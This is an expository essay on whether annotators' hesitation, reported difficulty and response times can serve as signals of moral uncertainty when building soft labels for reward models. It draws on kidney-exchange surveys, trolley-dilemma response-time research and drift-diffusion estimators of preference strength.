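# Using human hesitation and reported difficulty as signals of moral uncertainty in training data

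## What a single label leaves out

AI developers pay people, called annotators, to answer questions and compare pieces of text, and then train models on the answers. An annotator may hesitate over a moral question, find the choice hard, or answer differently a week later, but the training data usually contain one answer and no sign of this doubt. Researchers might recover it from response times, self-reported difficulty and changes of answer.

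Suppose an annotator has one kidney to give and two patients who need it. Patient A is 30 and had five alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis. Patient B is 70 and had one drink a month. Neither has other major health problems. The annotator leans towards B, because A's drinking may have contributed to the illness, then considers that A is forty years younger, and after most of a minute picks A. The dataset gains one row labelled "A", the same row it would gain from an annotator who picked A in three seconds without any qualms.

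*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) studied how to use ordinary people's moral judgments to break ties in a kidney exchange, where patients with a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another. A tie occurs when several sets of trades would help equally many patients. The team described each patient by age, drinking, and whether they had skin cancer in remission, with two values for each, which makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. The 289 participants, recruited online, each chose one patient from every pair, making 8,092 choices in all. The fastest participant finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds a pair, and the slowest took 38.5 minutes, but the team scored the profiles from the choices alone.

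### From an answer to a reward model

A hard label is a single recorded answer with no trace of doubt or dissent. When several annotators answer the same question, the usual practice is to reduce their answers to one. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers express preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe reward models that learn the majority label, and developers who filter out or downweight the items on which people disagree most. Under a majority rule, the label is "A" whether the vote for A was six to four or ten to nothing.

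The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard entry in a chatbot preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. It warns that people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some projects also let annotators record a tie. This helps a little, but an annotator who slightly prefers one response must still either overstate that preference by choosing it or hide the preference by recording a tie.

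To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule by which the chance of preferring one option rises with the difference between the options' scores:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

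Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 people who choose between each pair. Of these people, 63 prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. In their equivalent form of the model, each patient has a positive strength p, whose logarithm is the score in the formula above, and the chance that a wins against b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). With a's strength set to 1.00, the best fit is 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These strengths predict 64, 71 and 59 wins per hundred, which differ slightly from the counts because only two strengths can vary to fit three proportions.

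A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons so that it can score an AI system's outputs. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into one number. For each pair in the data, the training procedure tries to make this quantity small:

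loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that fitting a reward model to comparisons is logistic regression on score differences. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which many later systems followed, used a reward model trained on comparisons of replies to about 33,000 prompts. Newer recipes rely heavily on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, as it can't for a moral question like who should have had the kidney. Some of these recipes still use preference reward models at a late stage.

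When a close call gets a hard label, training on that item always pushes towards more confidence, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies' scores widens. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply leads by 1 point, 0.05 at 3 points, and less than 0.01 at 5. A soft label instead uses a probability for each possible answer as the training target. With 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, the loss is −0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P), where P is the model's probability for A. This loss is smallest at P = 0.6, a gap of about 0.41 points, and widening the gap beyond that raises the loss.

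Hard labels can produce the same small gap if there are enough of them. When 60 people in 100 pick A, the gap that best fits their answers is again 0.41. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore represent a close call, but only if the training data contains conflicting answers on the same item or on similar ones. When each item has one label, the first annotator's minute of hesitation doesn't affect the fit.

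The model also needs assumptions that matter a lot for moral questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number per option determines them, only the gap between the numbers counts, and it doesn't matter which annotator answered. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Freedman and colleagues relied on the last one when they pooled everybody's answers into a single set of scores. Those scores turn a majority in the survey into a fixed rule. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that an algorithm using them will always save a patient with the first profile over a patient with the second.

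A gap in scores also doesn't measure preference strength, meaning how much better one option seems to a person than the other. In the kidney survey, the top profile scored 1 and the runner-up 0.24, but Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the first patient is four times as important. The ratio reflects how rarely anyone chose against the top profile, and people can choose almost unanimously even when they all think the two options are close.

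### Doubt about what is right

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right, as distinct from doubt about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

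The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses "moral uncertainty" only for doubt about fundamental moral principles. MacAskill and colleagues also use it for doubt about a particular consideration, such as whether killing is as bad as letting die. The wider use suits annotation better, because someone who hesitates over the two patients may have no views on utilitarianism and may only be wondering whether past drinking should count.

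This kind of doubt comes in degrees. Philosophers express it as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. MacAskill and colleagues do this without assuming that anyone's credences are precise. The annotator might have a credence of 0.6 that A should get the kidney and 0.4 that B should. A soft label for moral uncertainty would have to record something like those two numbers.

An annotator's credence that an option is right is different from the probability in the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the chance that the annotator chooses that option. An annotator with a credence of 0.6 in A may sensibly pick A every time, or may even pick B. Many philosophers think that the stakes should count as well as the probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the reason: it seems better to do something with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong than something with a 49%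 chance of being an atrocity. A person who reasons this way will sometimes choose the option that is less likely to be right. The recorded answer then hides how much doubt the person had and misstates which option they thought was more likely to be right.

### States that resemble moral uncertainty

Factual doubt is, in principle, the easiest kind to distinguish. In a well-known case, a doctor named Jill can treat a minor skin complaint with three drugs. Drug A will help but not cure the patient. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She can be certain about what matters morally and still lack this fact. The kidney survey has a similar gap. Some of its patients have skin cancer in remission, and Freedman and colleagues remark that anyone making such judgments for real should have expert advice on the prognosis. An annotator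 who hesitates over that detail may only be unsure about the prognosis, in which case an oncologist's answer would resolve the doubt.

Real hesitation often has mixed causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who could join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, for whom he was the only consolation. Some readers think the choice is hard because the student can't foresee the consequences, and that he would know what to do if he knew whether he would make any difference to the war. Others think the two obligations are equally strong and that no forecast would help. The student's agony would look the same on either reading.

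Economists call a person indifferent between two options when both seem equally good to them, even if they care deeply about the choice. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. Philosophers call such a case symmetrical because every reason to save one child is also a reason to save the other. Sophie need not doubt the moral weight of either life, and some philosophers hold that she clearly ought to save one or the other. Yet few choices are harder to make, so a measure based only on the pain of choosing would rate her as extremely uncertain.

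*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers who model preferences commonly assume people always have a strict preference unless the options are roughly equal or cannot be compared. Psychologists and economists have found other reasons for not choosing. Both options may be too bad to choose, or both may be very good. Each may be better in some ways and worse in others. People facing a moral choice may also want someone else to take responsibility.

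Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, defines two things as incomparable in a given respect when no positive value relation holds between them, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. A standard example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses desserts to explain a test that separates such cases from equality. Suppose someone finds that lemon sorbet and apple pie each taste no better than the other. Whipped cream is then added to the pie, making it definitely better than before. If the two desserts had been equally good, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet. If the person still cannot rank them, the original desserts were not equally good.

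The same test would work on the kidney patients, by cutting patient A's drinking from five drinks a day to four and seeing whether the annotator now favours A. If the annotator is still undecided, that rules out equality, but it does not distinguish incomparability from moral uncertainty, because an annotator who doesn't know how much drinking should count would also stay undecided. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain the dessert case, since people are the authority on what tastes better to them, and then extends the argument to weightier choices. In Chang's view, the options in hard choices are often "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. The extension is less secure for moral questions, where few people would claim that authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* also reports philosophers who think such options only seem impossible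 to rank because people know too little, and others who blame the vagueness of the word "better". A single scale of scores hides this dispute, since equal options, incomparable options and options about which a person is evenly undecided can all have a gap near zero.

Between-person disagreement, where different people give different answers to the same question, is the easiest of these states to mistake for uncertainty because it also produces a split vote. In one group of ten annotators, six are certain that A should have the kidney and four are certain that B should. In a second group of ten, everyone has a credence of 0.6 in A, and six of them pick A. Both groups vote six to four, and the Bradley–Terry model fits both with the same gap of 0.41, although nobody in the first group had any doubt. If everyone in the second group instead chose A because it seemed the likelier answer, the vote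 would be unanimous even though they were all unsure.

### Three signals and the test they face

Since neither one answer nor a count of answers reveals how sure each person was, the evidence has to come from the individual annotator.

Response time is the time from seeing a question to answering it. It is used on the idea that close choices take longer, which drift-diffusion models explain by noisy evidence building up until it reaches a boundary. Stated difficulty is a person's report of how hard, close or uncertain a choice was, given on a rating scale or, in some surveys, by opting for a coin flip. Within-person wavering is one person giving different answers to the same question on different occasions.

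Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, distinguishes a construct from the indicator used to measure it. Here the construct is moral uncertainty, and each signal is a candidate indicator. A good indicator should vary with a person's doubt about what is right and vary little with anything else. The second condition is harder to meet. Response time must not rise merely because a description is long or a medical term is unfamiliar, and stated difficulty must not rise merely because the choice is painful, as it was for Sophie. Wavering is ambiguous too, because people also change their answers when they never had a view. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts. That rate may reflect a weak preference that is worth training on, no preference at all, or a response to wording and presentation order that a model should not learn.

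A signal can also fail the first condition. An annotator who has decided to always favour the younger patient will answer quickly and consistently, but may still have serious doubts about the rule.

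## What a slow answer to a moral question shows

Response time is the easiest of the three signals to collect, because an annotation website can log it automatically. It is harder to interpret, because a slow answer can have different causes that require opposite corrections to the data. An annotator who spends a minute on the two kidney patients may have rejected a quick gut reaction after thinking it through, and a developer might want to give that considered answer extra weight. Or the two patients' claims may have seemed nearly equal for the whole minute. In that case the answer was close to a coin flip, and a soft label of 0.55 would describe it better than a hard label.

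Psychologists have argued over these interpretations since 2001, mostly using sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases where someone can save several people by killing one. They call the answer that saves more people "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their consequences, and the refusal to kill "deontological", after theories that judge acts by duties and rights. These labels describe the answers, and many people who give a utilitarian answer are not utilitarians.

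### An intuition and an override

In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing, although one person dies and five live either way. Greene (2001) proposed in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an automatic emotional response, and that the thought of hitting a switch mostly doesn't. Anyone who approves of pushing must override that response, which should take extra time. A similar delay occurs in the Stroop task, where people are slow to say "green" when the word "red" appears in green ink.

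To test this, Greene's team had people judge 60 dilemmas while in a brain scanner. Two coders had sorted the moral dilemmas into "personal" cases, such as the footbridge or throwing people off a sinking lifeboat, and "impersonal" ones, such as the trolley or keeping the money from a lost wallet. In the personal cases, people who judged the proposed act "appropriate" took significantly longer than people who judged it "inappropriate". There was no such difference in the impersonal or non-moral cases. These response times came from only nine participants.

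Greene developed the idea into the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which posits a fast, automatic process that favours deontological answers and a slower, effortful one that supports utilitarian answers. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, a 2004 paper by Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, added brain-imaging evidence that emotional and "cognitive" processes both contribute to moral judgment and sometimes compete. In a 2008 experiment, Greene's group tried to interfere with the slow process directly. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, digits scrolled across the screen beneath each dilemma, and some participants had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. If utilitarian answers need mental effort, this extra task should make them slower or rarer. It slowed them but did not change the speed of deontological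 answers.

The timing result from 2001 has held up less well. McGuire and colleagues showed in 2009 that it came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone rejected the proposed act. Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, reproduced this pattern with 91 students. The effect appeared when Koop averaged over all the dilemmas and disappeared when he left out those where no more than 5% of people accepted the proposed act.

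| Personal dilemmas in Koop's first experiment | Utilitarian answers | Deontological answers |
|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | 4.22 seconds | 3.60 seconds |
| Without near-unanimous refusals | 4.21 seconds | 4.17 seconds |

Only the average response time for deontological answers changed. When a dilemma proposes something that almost everyone finds outrageous, people say no at once. These quick refusals lower the deontological average, but the dilemma barely affects the utilitarian average because hardly anyone says yes.

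### Two tendencies in balance

Jonathan Baron and colleagues offered another explanation, the conflict account, in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012). They proposed that the pull towards saving more lives and the pull against killing compete on equal terms, and that people take longest when the two are about equally strong.

The Rasch model comes from ability testing, where it predicts whether a given person will get a given question right. Baron and colleagues used it to predict whether a person will give the utilitarian answer:

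P(utilitarian answer) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty).

This model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares a person with a dilemma instead of comparing two options. "Ability" is a person's tendency to give utilitarian answers, and "difficulty" is how strongly a dilemma discourages them. Neither word implies that utilitarian answers are better, and the model would work equally well if the two answers were swapped. When ability equals difficulty, the person is equally likely to give either answer. When ability is 2 points higher, the chance of a utilitarian answer is 88%.

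An invented example shows why rare answers tend to be slow. Suppose many people with the same ability answer three dilemmas. The first is too difficult for them by 3 points, the second by 2, and the third matches their ability. Under the model, 5%, 12% and 50% of the answers are utilitarian. Suppose also that people take longer when the split is closer, spending 2, 3 and 5 seconds on the three dilemmas, whichever answer they give. Utilitarian answers then average 4.4 seconds, because most come from the third dilemma, while deontological answers come mostly from the first two and average 3.0 seconds. An experimenter who saw only the averages might conclude that utilitarian answers require more thought, although both answers took equally long on every dilemma. If the dilemmas were too easy by the same amounts instead, the deontological answers would be slower on average.

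Baron and colleagues found this pattern in five existing data sets. People took longest to respond when their ability matched the dilemma's difficulty. Those who rarely gave utilitarian answers were slower on dilemmas where such answers came easily to others, and those who often gave them were slower on the hard dilemmas. Both yes and no answers were slowest when they had a low probability under the model.

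The balance point also allows a fair comparison of the two theories, because neither answer is rarer there and so rarity cannot make one slower. If utilitarian answers needed an extra step of reasoning, they should still take longer, but Baron and colleagues found that both answers took the same time. In 2017, Baron and Gürçay extended the work to 26 data sets. Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) write in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* that this meta-analysis also supported the conflict account over the dual-process one.

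### Reasoning backwards from speed

The same problem arises in research on money and cooperation. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, call this mistake a reverse inference. Even if intuitive choices are fast, a fast choice need not be intuitive, because people also choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option. They imagine an experimenter testing whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. If the experimenter stocks excellent ales and mediocre bourbons, people will pick the ales quickly, and the experimenter will conclude that they intuitively favour ale. Another experimenter with better bourbons would conclude the opposite from the same drinkers.

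Krajbich and colleagues' first data set shows how easily response times can be misread. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between an allocation of money that favoured themselves and one that gave more to somebody else. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, a difference that could be mistaken for evidence that selfishness comes naturally. Participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, and the more selfish a person was, the longer their generous choices took compared with their selfish ones. The researchers then estimated how much each participant valued money going to other people. When the two options were equally far apart in value to the person choosing, generous and selfish decisions took the same time.

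In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided quickly gave more to a common pot, and suggested that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues showed that an experimenter can reverse this effect. They repeated the game with 175 people, varied how much each member of a group of four received for every unit someone put in, and compared the faster half of the participants with the slower half.

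| Return to each member per unit given | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave less than the slower half when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap, though the gap in the middle row could be chance. If speed revealed an intuition to cooperate, the faster half should have given more in every row.

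*Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015) reports seven studies of cooperation. People took longer to choose intermediate contributions than very selfish or very cooperative ones. Making people feel more conflicted slowed their decisions and led them to choose more intermediate amounts. Encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation but did not change how conflicted they felt. At least in these games, then, people can feel more conflicted without reflecting more.

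### Following the hand

Koop tracked mouse movements to see whether people changed sides while deciding, which a response time alone cannot show. Participants read a dilemma, clicked a box at the bottom of the screen to reveal the proposed act, and then moved the pointer to "yes" or "no" in the upper corners while the computer recorded its position 100 times a second. If reasoning has to override an intuition, people who end up approving of a personal killing should often start towards "no" and then turn towards "yes".

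The pointers crossed the midline between the two answers about once per trial on average, and utilitarian answers didn't involve more crossings. In the personal dilemmas, the averages were 0.94 for utilitarian answers and 1.03 for deontological ones, a difference well within chance. But on dilemmas that participants later rated as hard, the pointers curved more towards the rejected answer, changed direction more often and crossed the midline more often, whichever answer participants gave.

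Koop ran a second experiment with 96 students, using more carefully matched dilemmas and offering two described actions as answers instead of "yes" and "no". This time people reversed more often on the way to deontological answers, the opposite of what the override story predicts. Koop advises caution because the result largely disappears when a few dilemmas are excluded, ones to which nearly everyone gave the utilitarian answer. This looks like the 2001 artefact in reverse, since the deontological answers are now the rare ones.

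These findings are evidence against the view that intuition always comes first and reasoning second. They are compatible with two processes running at the same time, as Koop points out, and with a single process of weighing reasons.

Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, asked whether people who give the supposedly automatic deontological answer notice the case for saving more people. In their comparison case, a person would have to kill five to save one, so the objection to harming and the aim of saving more people both favour refusing. Their earlier study found that people who gave deontological answers were slower and less confident when these considerations conflicted than when they agreed. In the 2017 experiments, participants also had to memorise a pattern of dots while they answered. The drop in confidence was just as large under a demanding version of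 this task. They conclude that the conflict may be between two intuitions, one against harming and one in favour of saving more people. If they are right, an annotator can feel torn without having done much reasoning.

### How closely time tracks conflict

Rosas and colleagues asked people directly about conflict and varied how evenly balanced the dilemmas were. In the version with the weakest case for killing, killing one person would save five. Other versions raised the number saved to 100,000, made the victim someone who would die anyway, or made the victim a guilty person threatening five innocent lives. Across three studies, with 100, 80 and 284 participants, people judged each killing on a four-point scale from "totally wrong" to "totally right" and rated the intensity of any conflict they had felt.

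People who chose the two middle answers reported more conflict than people who chose either extreme. Conflict also tended to be highest when the case for killing was moderately strong, although the difference from the weakest case was not statistically significant. When the case for killing was weak, people more willing to approve of it felt more torn than those less willing, but when the case was strong, they felt less torn. The dual-process theory does not easily explain this reversal, since every scenario involved the same kind of up-close killing to save a greater number of lives.

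Response time was weakly related to reported conflict. Rosas and colleagues timed the moral judgment only in their second study, with 80 students in Bogotá. The rank correlation between response time and reported conflict was 0.28, so differences in conflict account for about 8% of the variation in the ranking of response times (0.28 squared). The times also did not form a neat upside-down U across the answer scale. In some scenarios, people who answered "totally right" took a long time without reporting more conflict. A developer who treated every slow answer in this study as a sign of conflict would often have been wrong.

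A much larger data set comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, analysed 22,451 judgments by 1,727 visitors in the United States. Their model gives each visitor weights for features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. It adds up the weighted features on each side and passes the difference through the same sigmoid function to get the probability p that the visitor would make the car swerve. Kim and colleagues measured certainty as the distance between p and 0.5. They excluded response times over two minutes, since visitors could leave and come back, and found that people were slower when p was near 0.5.

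This result is the closest to what an annotation project would need, because it comes from moral choices that ordinary people made unsupervised while a website timed them. But Kim and colleagues present it as a plot with no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how much one visitor's response time would reveal about one choice. They also mention no correction for the number of characters in a scenario, which could affect reading time. Nobody asked the visitors how sure they were. The model inferred how close each decision was from the visitors' choices, and because a session had 13 scenarios, it estimated each visitor's weights partly from the group's. A p of 0.5 might mean that the visitor was torn, or only that the model could not estimate what the visitor cared about.

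### Whether more thought changes the answer

The dual-process theory can also be tested without measuring response times. If slow reasoning produces utilitarian answers, people who have to hurry or do a second task should give fewer of them. Some experiments have found this. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* reports fewer utilitarian judgments in high-conflict dilemmas when people had limited time, and more when they could reconsider without a limit. A much larger experiment did not. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the other group 45.3%, a difference that was not significant and was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

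The published research, taken together, shows that encouraging or hindering reflection has little effect on moral answers. Across 68 studies with 14,003 participants, these manipulations shifted answers in the predicted direction by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). The average was 0.05 for high-conflict personal dilemmas, where the theory predicts the largest effect. One correction for unpublished results lowers the overall average to −0.02. Supporters can point to the studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked, where the effect was statistically significant but still small, at 0.11.

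The theory has better support from comparisons between people. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with 4,204 participants. People who reasoned better, or who were more inclined to reason, tended to prefer utilitarian solutions. Because such people might simply mind harming others less, several of the studies added dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good, so that concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both favour refusing. Researchers can estimate the two separately by comparing a person's answers to both kinds of dilemma. Patil and colleagues found that reasoning was associated with concern for outcomes and unrelated to aversion to harm.

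This is good evidence that reasoning is related to utilitarian judgment. But it concerns differences between people, so a developer can't use it to tell which of one annotator's answers involved more reasoning. A careful reasoner may answer the trolley case in two seconds because they thought about it years ago.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, defend a more flexible use of response times. They accept that an answer's speed does not show whether it was intuitive or deliberate, and note that many dual-process theorists already agreed. In their theory, people first produce quick and possibly competing answers, then may notice the competition, and then start to reason. Their main evidence comes from probability puzzles. In one, people were told that a man came from a group made up almost entirely of nurses but that he sounded like a doctor. They took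 about five seconds longer to answer than when the two clues agreed, whichever answer they gave. Pennycook and colleagues think the conflict triggers the reasoning. If the same holds for moral questions, a slow answer could reflect both a close conflict and extra thought.

### What a developer can infer from a slow answer

Both camps therefore expect many slow answers to involve conflict. They disagree about whether deliberation follows, and response times don't show that it did or that it improved the answer. An annotator may spend a minute going back and forth between the same two thoughts. The evidence gives some support for treating a slow answer as a sign that the moral question was a closer call, but none for giving that answer more weight on the assumption that it is wiser.

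A conflict between closely matched options doesn't always involve moral uncertainty, as with Sophie's choice between her children. A quick answer doesn't rule out conflict either, because the memory-task experiments suggest that people can sense a conflict without stopping to deliberate.

The experiments also kept reading time out of their measurements better than most annotation projects do. Koop started timing only after participants had read the dilemma, and Rosas and colleagues put the moral question on a separate screen from the story. If an annotation site starts timing when two long chatbot replies appear, much of the time it records will be spent reading.

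## Turning response time into strength of preference

If close choices take longer, a developer might be able to estimate how close a choice was from how long the annotator took. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed ways to estimate preference strength by combining each answer with its response time. Most of the proposals start from the drift-diffusion model, a psychological model of choice that predicts both what people answer and how long they take.

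### The drift-diffusion model

The model represents a decision as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. For the two kidney patients, thinking about A's age might push the tally up, towards A, and thinking about A's drinking might push it down, towards B. The tally moves by an average of v per second, with random noise around that trend. This rate, called the drift, represents preference strength and is negative when the person prefers B. The person answers A when the tally reaches +b and B when it reaches −b. The decision boundary, b, is how much evidence the person requires before answering, so a cautious person has a high b.

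If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the model gives two formulas:

P(choose A) = sigmoid(2bv)

mean time = (b/v) tanh(bv)

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. When v is 0, the mean time is b². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2bv, so the drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities as the usual reward model and also predicts response time.

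A short argument connects the two formulas. Count each answer of A as +1 and each answer of B as −1, and call the average over many answers the mean signed choice. The tally moves by v per second, so when the person answers it has moved, on average, by v times the mean time. But it always stops at +b or −b, so its average stopping point is also b times the mean signed choice. Setting the two equal gives

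mean signed choice / mean time = v/b.

In other words, a person who quickly and consistently chooses the same option has a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built the first of the recent methods on this equation.

### Why the slowest annotator can be the surest

The result is v/b, so it depends on both the strength of the preference (v) and the annotator's caution (b). Suppose three annotators each answer the same kind of question many times.

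| Annotator | b | v | Chance of choosing A | Mean time in seconds | Signed choice / time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 1.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 2.18 | 0.13 |
| Clear | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Clear and cautious | 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 2.99 | 0.33 |

The cautious annotator is the slowest of the three and almost never chooses B. A developer who took slowness as a sign of doubt would give this person's answers the softest labels, when they should be the hardest. Dividing by the mean time correctly ranks the cautious annotator's preference above the torn one's, but makes it look half as strong as the clear annotator's, although v is 1 for both. Using choices alone makes it look twice as strong, because the Bradley–Terry gap, 2bv, is 6 for the cautious annotator and 3 for the clear one.

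With enough answers from one person, these two errors cancel out. Half the Bradley–Terry gap is bv, and multiplying it by v/b gives v². This is 3 × 0.33, or 1, for the cautious annotator and 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.04, for the torn annotator. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, the correct value for the torn annotator. But the calculation needs a reliable estimate of how often each person chooses A, and one answer per item doesn't provide that.

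Caution also changes within a person, including when they make moral judgments. *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution* reports two experiments in which 122 people in total judged how others had shared. Before each judgment, participants learned whether they would later get information about how deserving the recipient was. They answered more slowly when they expected this information, and in the fitted model, a wider decision boundary accounted for the delay. Telling annotators that a reviewer will check some of their answers might cause a similar shift.

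The participants were also slower to judge bad actions than good ones. In the model, this difference came from the drift and from a bias in the decision, which the experimenters interpret as a guard against judging others too harshly. Bias is a separate problem for the method because the equation above assumes that the tally starts halfway between the boundaries. Suppose an annotator with b = 1.5 has no preference but starts at +0.5. This person will choose A two times in three and take 2 seconds on average. The equation then gives v = 0.25, a stronger preference than the torn annotator has.

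### How much one response time reveals

Even when caution stays constant, single response times are very noisy. With b = 1.5 and no preference, the mean time is 2.25 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.84. About 40% of these coin-flip answers arrive faster than the clear annotator's average of 1.36 seconds. A developer who compares one coin-flip answer with one answer from the clear annotator, and guesses that the faster one reflects the stronger preference, will be right about 66% of the time. That figure assumes that the model is exactly true, both people are equally cautious and nobody needs time to read.

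Averaging over many answers reduces the noise, but how much it helps depends on how strong the preferences are. The table below assumes b = 1.5 and gives, for each level of v, the number of answers a developer would need for the difference between the two averages to be twice its standard error.

| Comparison | Answers needed, counting choices | Answers needed, averaging times |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 and v = 0.2 | about 90 | about 6,000 |
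| v = 1 and v = 2 | about 90 | about 12 |

Response times are good at separating strong preferences from very strong ones, because people who already choose A nearly every time can still get faster. They help little in telling a 50% chance of choosing A from a 65% chance, since the mean times are 2.25 and 2.18 seconds. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' theory and simulations, response times improved the estimates a lot for strong preferences and added little for weak ones, though they did no harm.

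Response time is a limited measure of moral uncertainty. It may help show that an annotator found a question easy, but among hard questions, where a soft label would make the most difference, it hardly shows whether the label should be 0.5 or 0.65.

### Estimators for larger datasets

Li and colleagues instead use response times to help find a person's favourite option within a fixed time. They give the example of an online shop that repeatedly asks whether a customer wants a product. Customers skip nearly everything, so their choices barely distinguish a product they dislike from one they almost bought, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike. For each pair of options, the method divides the average choice by the average response time, then fits a linear regression to the results. In simulations based on three real datasets, a system that used response times picked the wrong favourite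 less often than one that used choices alone.

The method needs several answers to the same pair, which datasets of chatbot replies rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, removed this requirement. They train one model to predict the mean time for a comparison from its content, and then use the prediction in place of an average over repeats. The obvious way to fit the reward gap r between two options would be to make

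(Y − r × t)²

as small as possible on average, where Y is the signed choice and t is the predicted mean time. Errors in t then pass straight into r. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 and b is 1, so that the mean signed choice is 0.46 and the mean time is 0.92 seconds. If the predicted time is 20% too long, the fitted gap comes out at 0.42.

Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

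where T is the recorded time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, which can come from choices alone. If t is too long by some amount, the last term grows by r times that amount and the middle term shrinks by r₀ times that amount. The two changes nearly cancel when r₀ is close to r. In the same example, with a first estimate of 0.45, the fitted gap is 0.49.

They also prove that, for linear reward models, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their own method grows much more slowly. This fits the earlier table, because large rewards mean strong preferences. Their largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. They simulated both the choices and the response times with a drift-diffusion model, taking the true preferences from an existing scoring model. The experiment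 therefore tests whether the method works when its assumptions hold, but can't show whether real annotators' response times fit those assumptions.

Both methods assume that one set of preferences lies behind all the answers. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study how a reward model could adapt to a new person after seeing a few of their choices, without retraining. They use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and prove that if it receives only choices, its predictions stay wrong for some new people however many examples it gets. This is again because doubling an already strong preference barely changes how often someone picks A, and the network's fixed linear calculation cannot undo that flattening. Adding response times solves the problem in theory, and it made predictions more robust in experiments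 on synthetic and real decisions.

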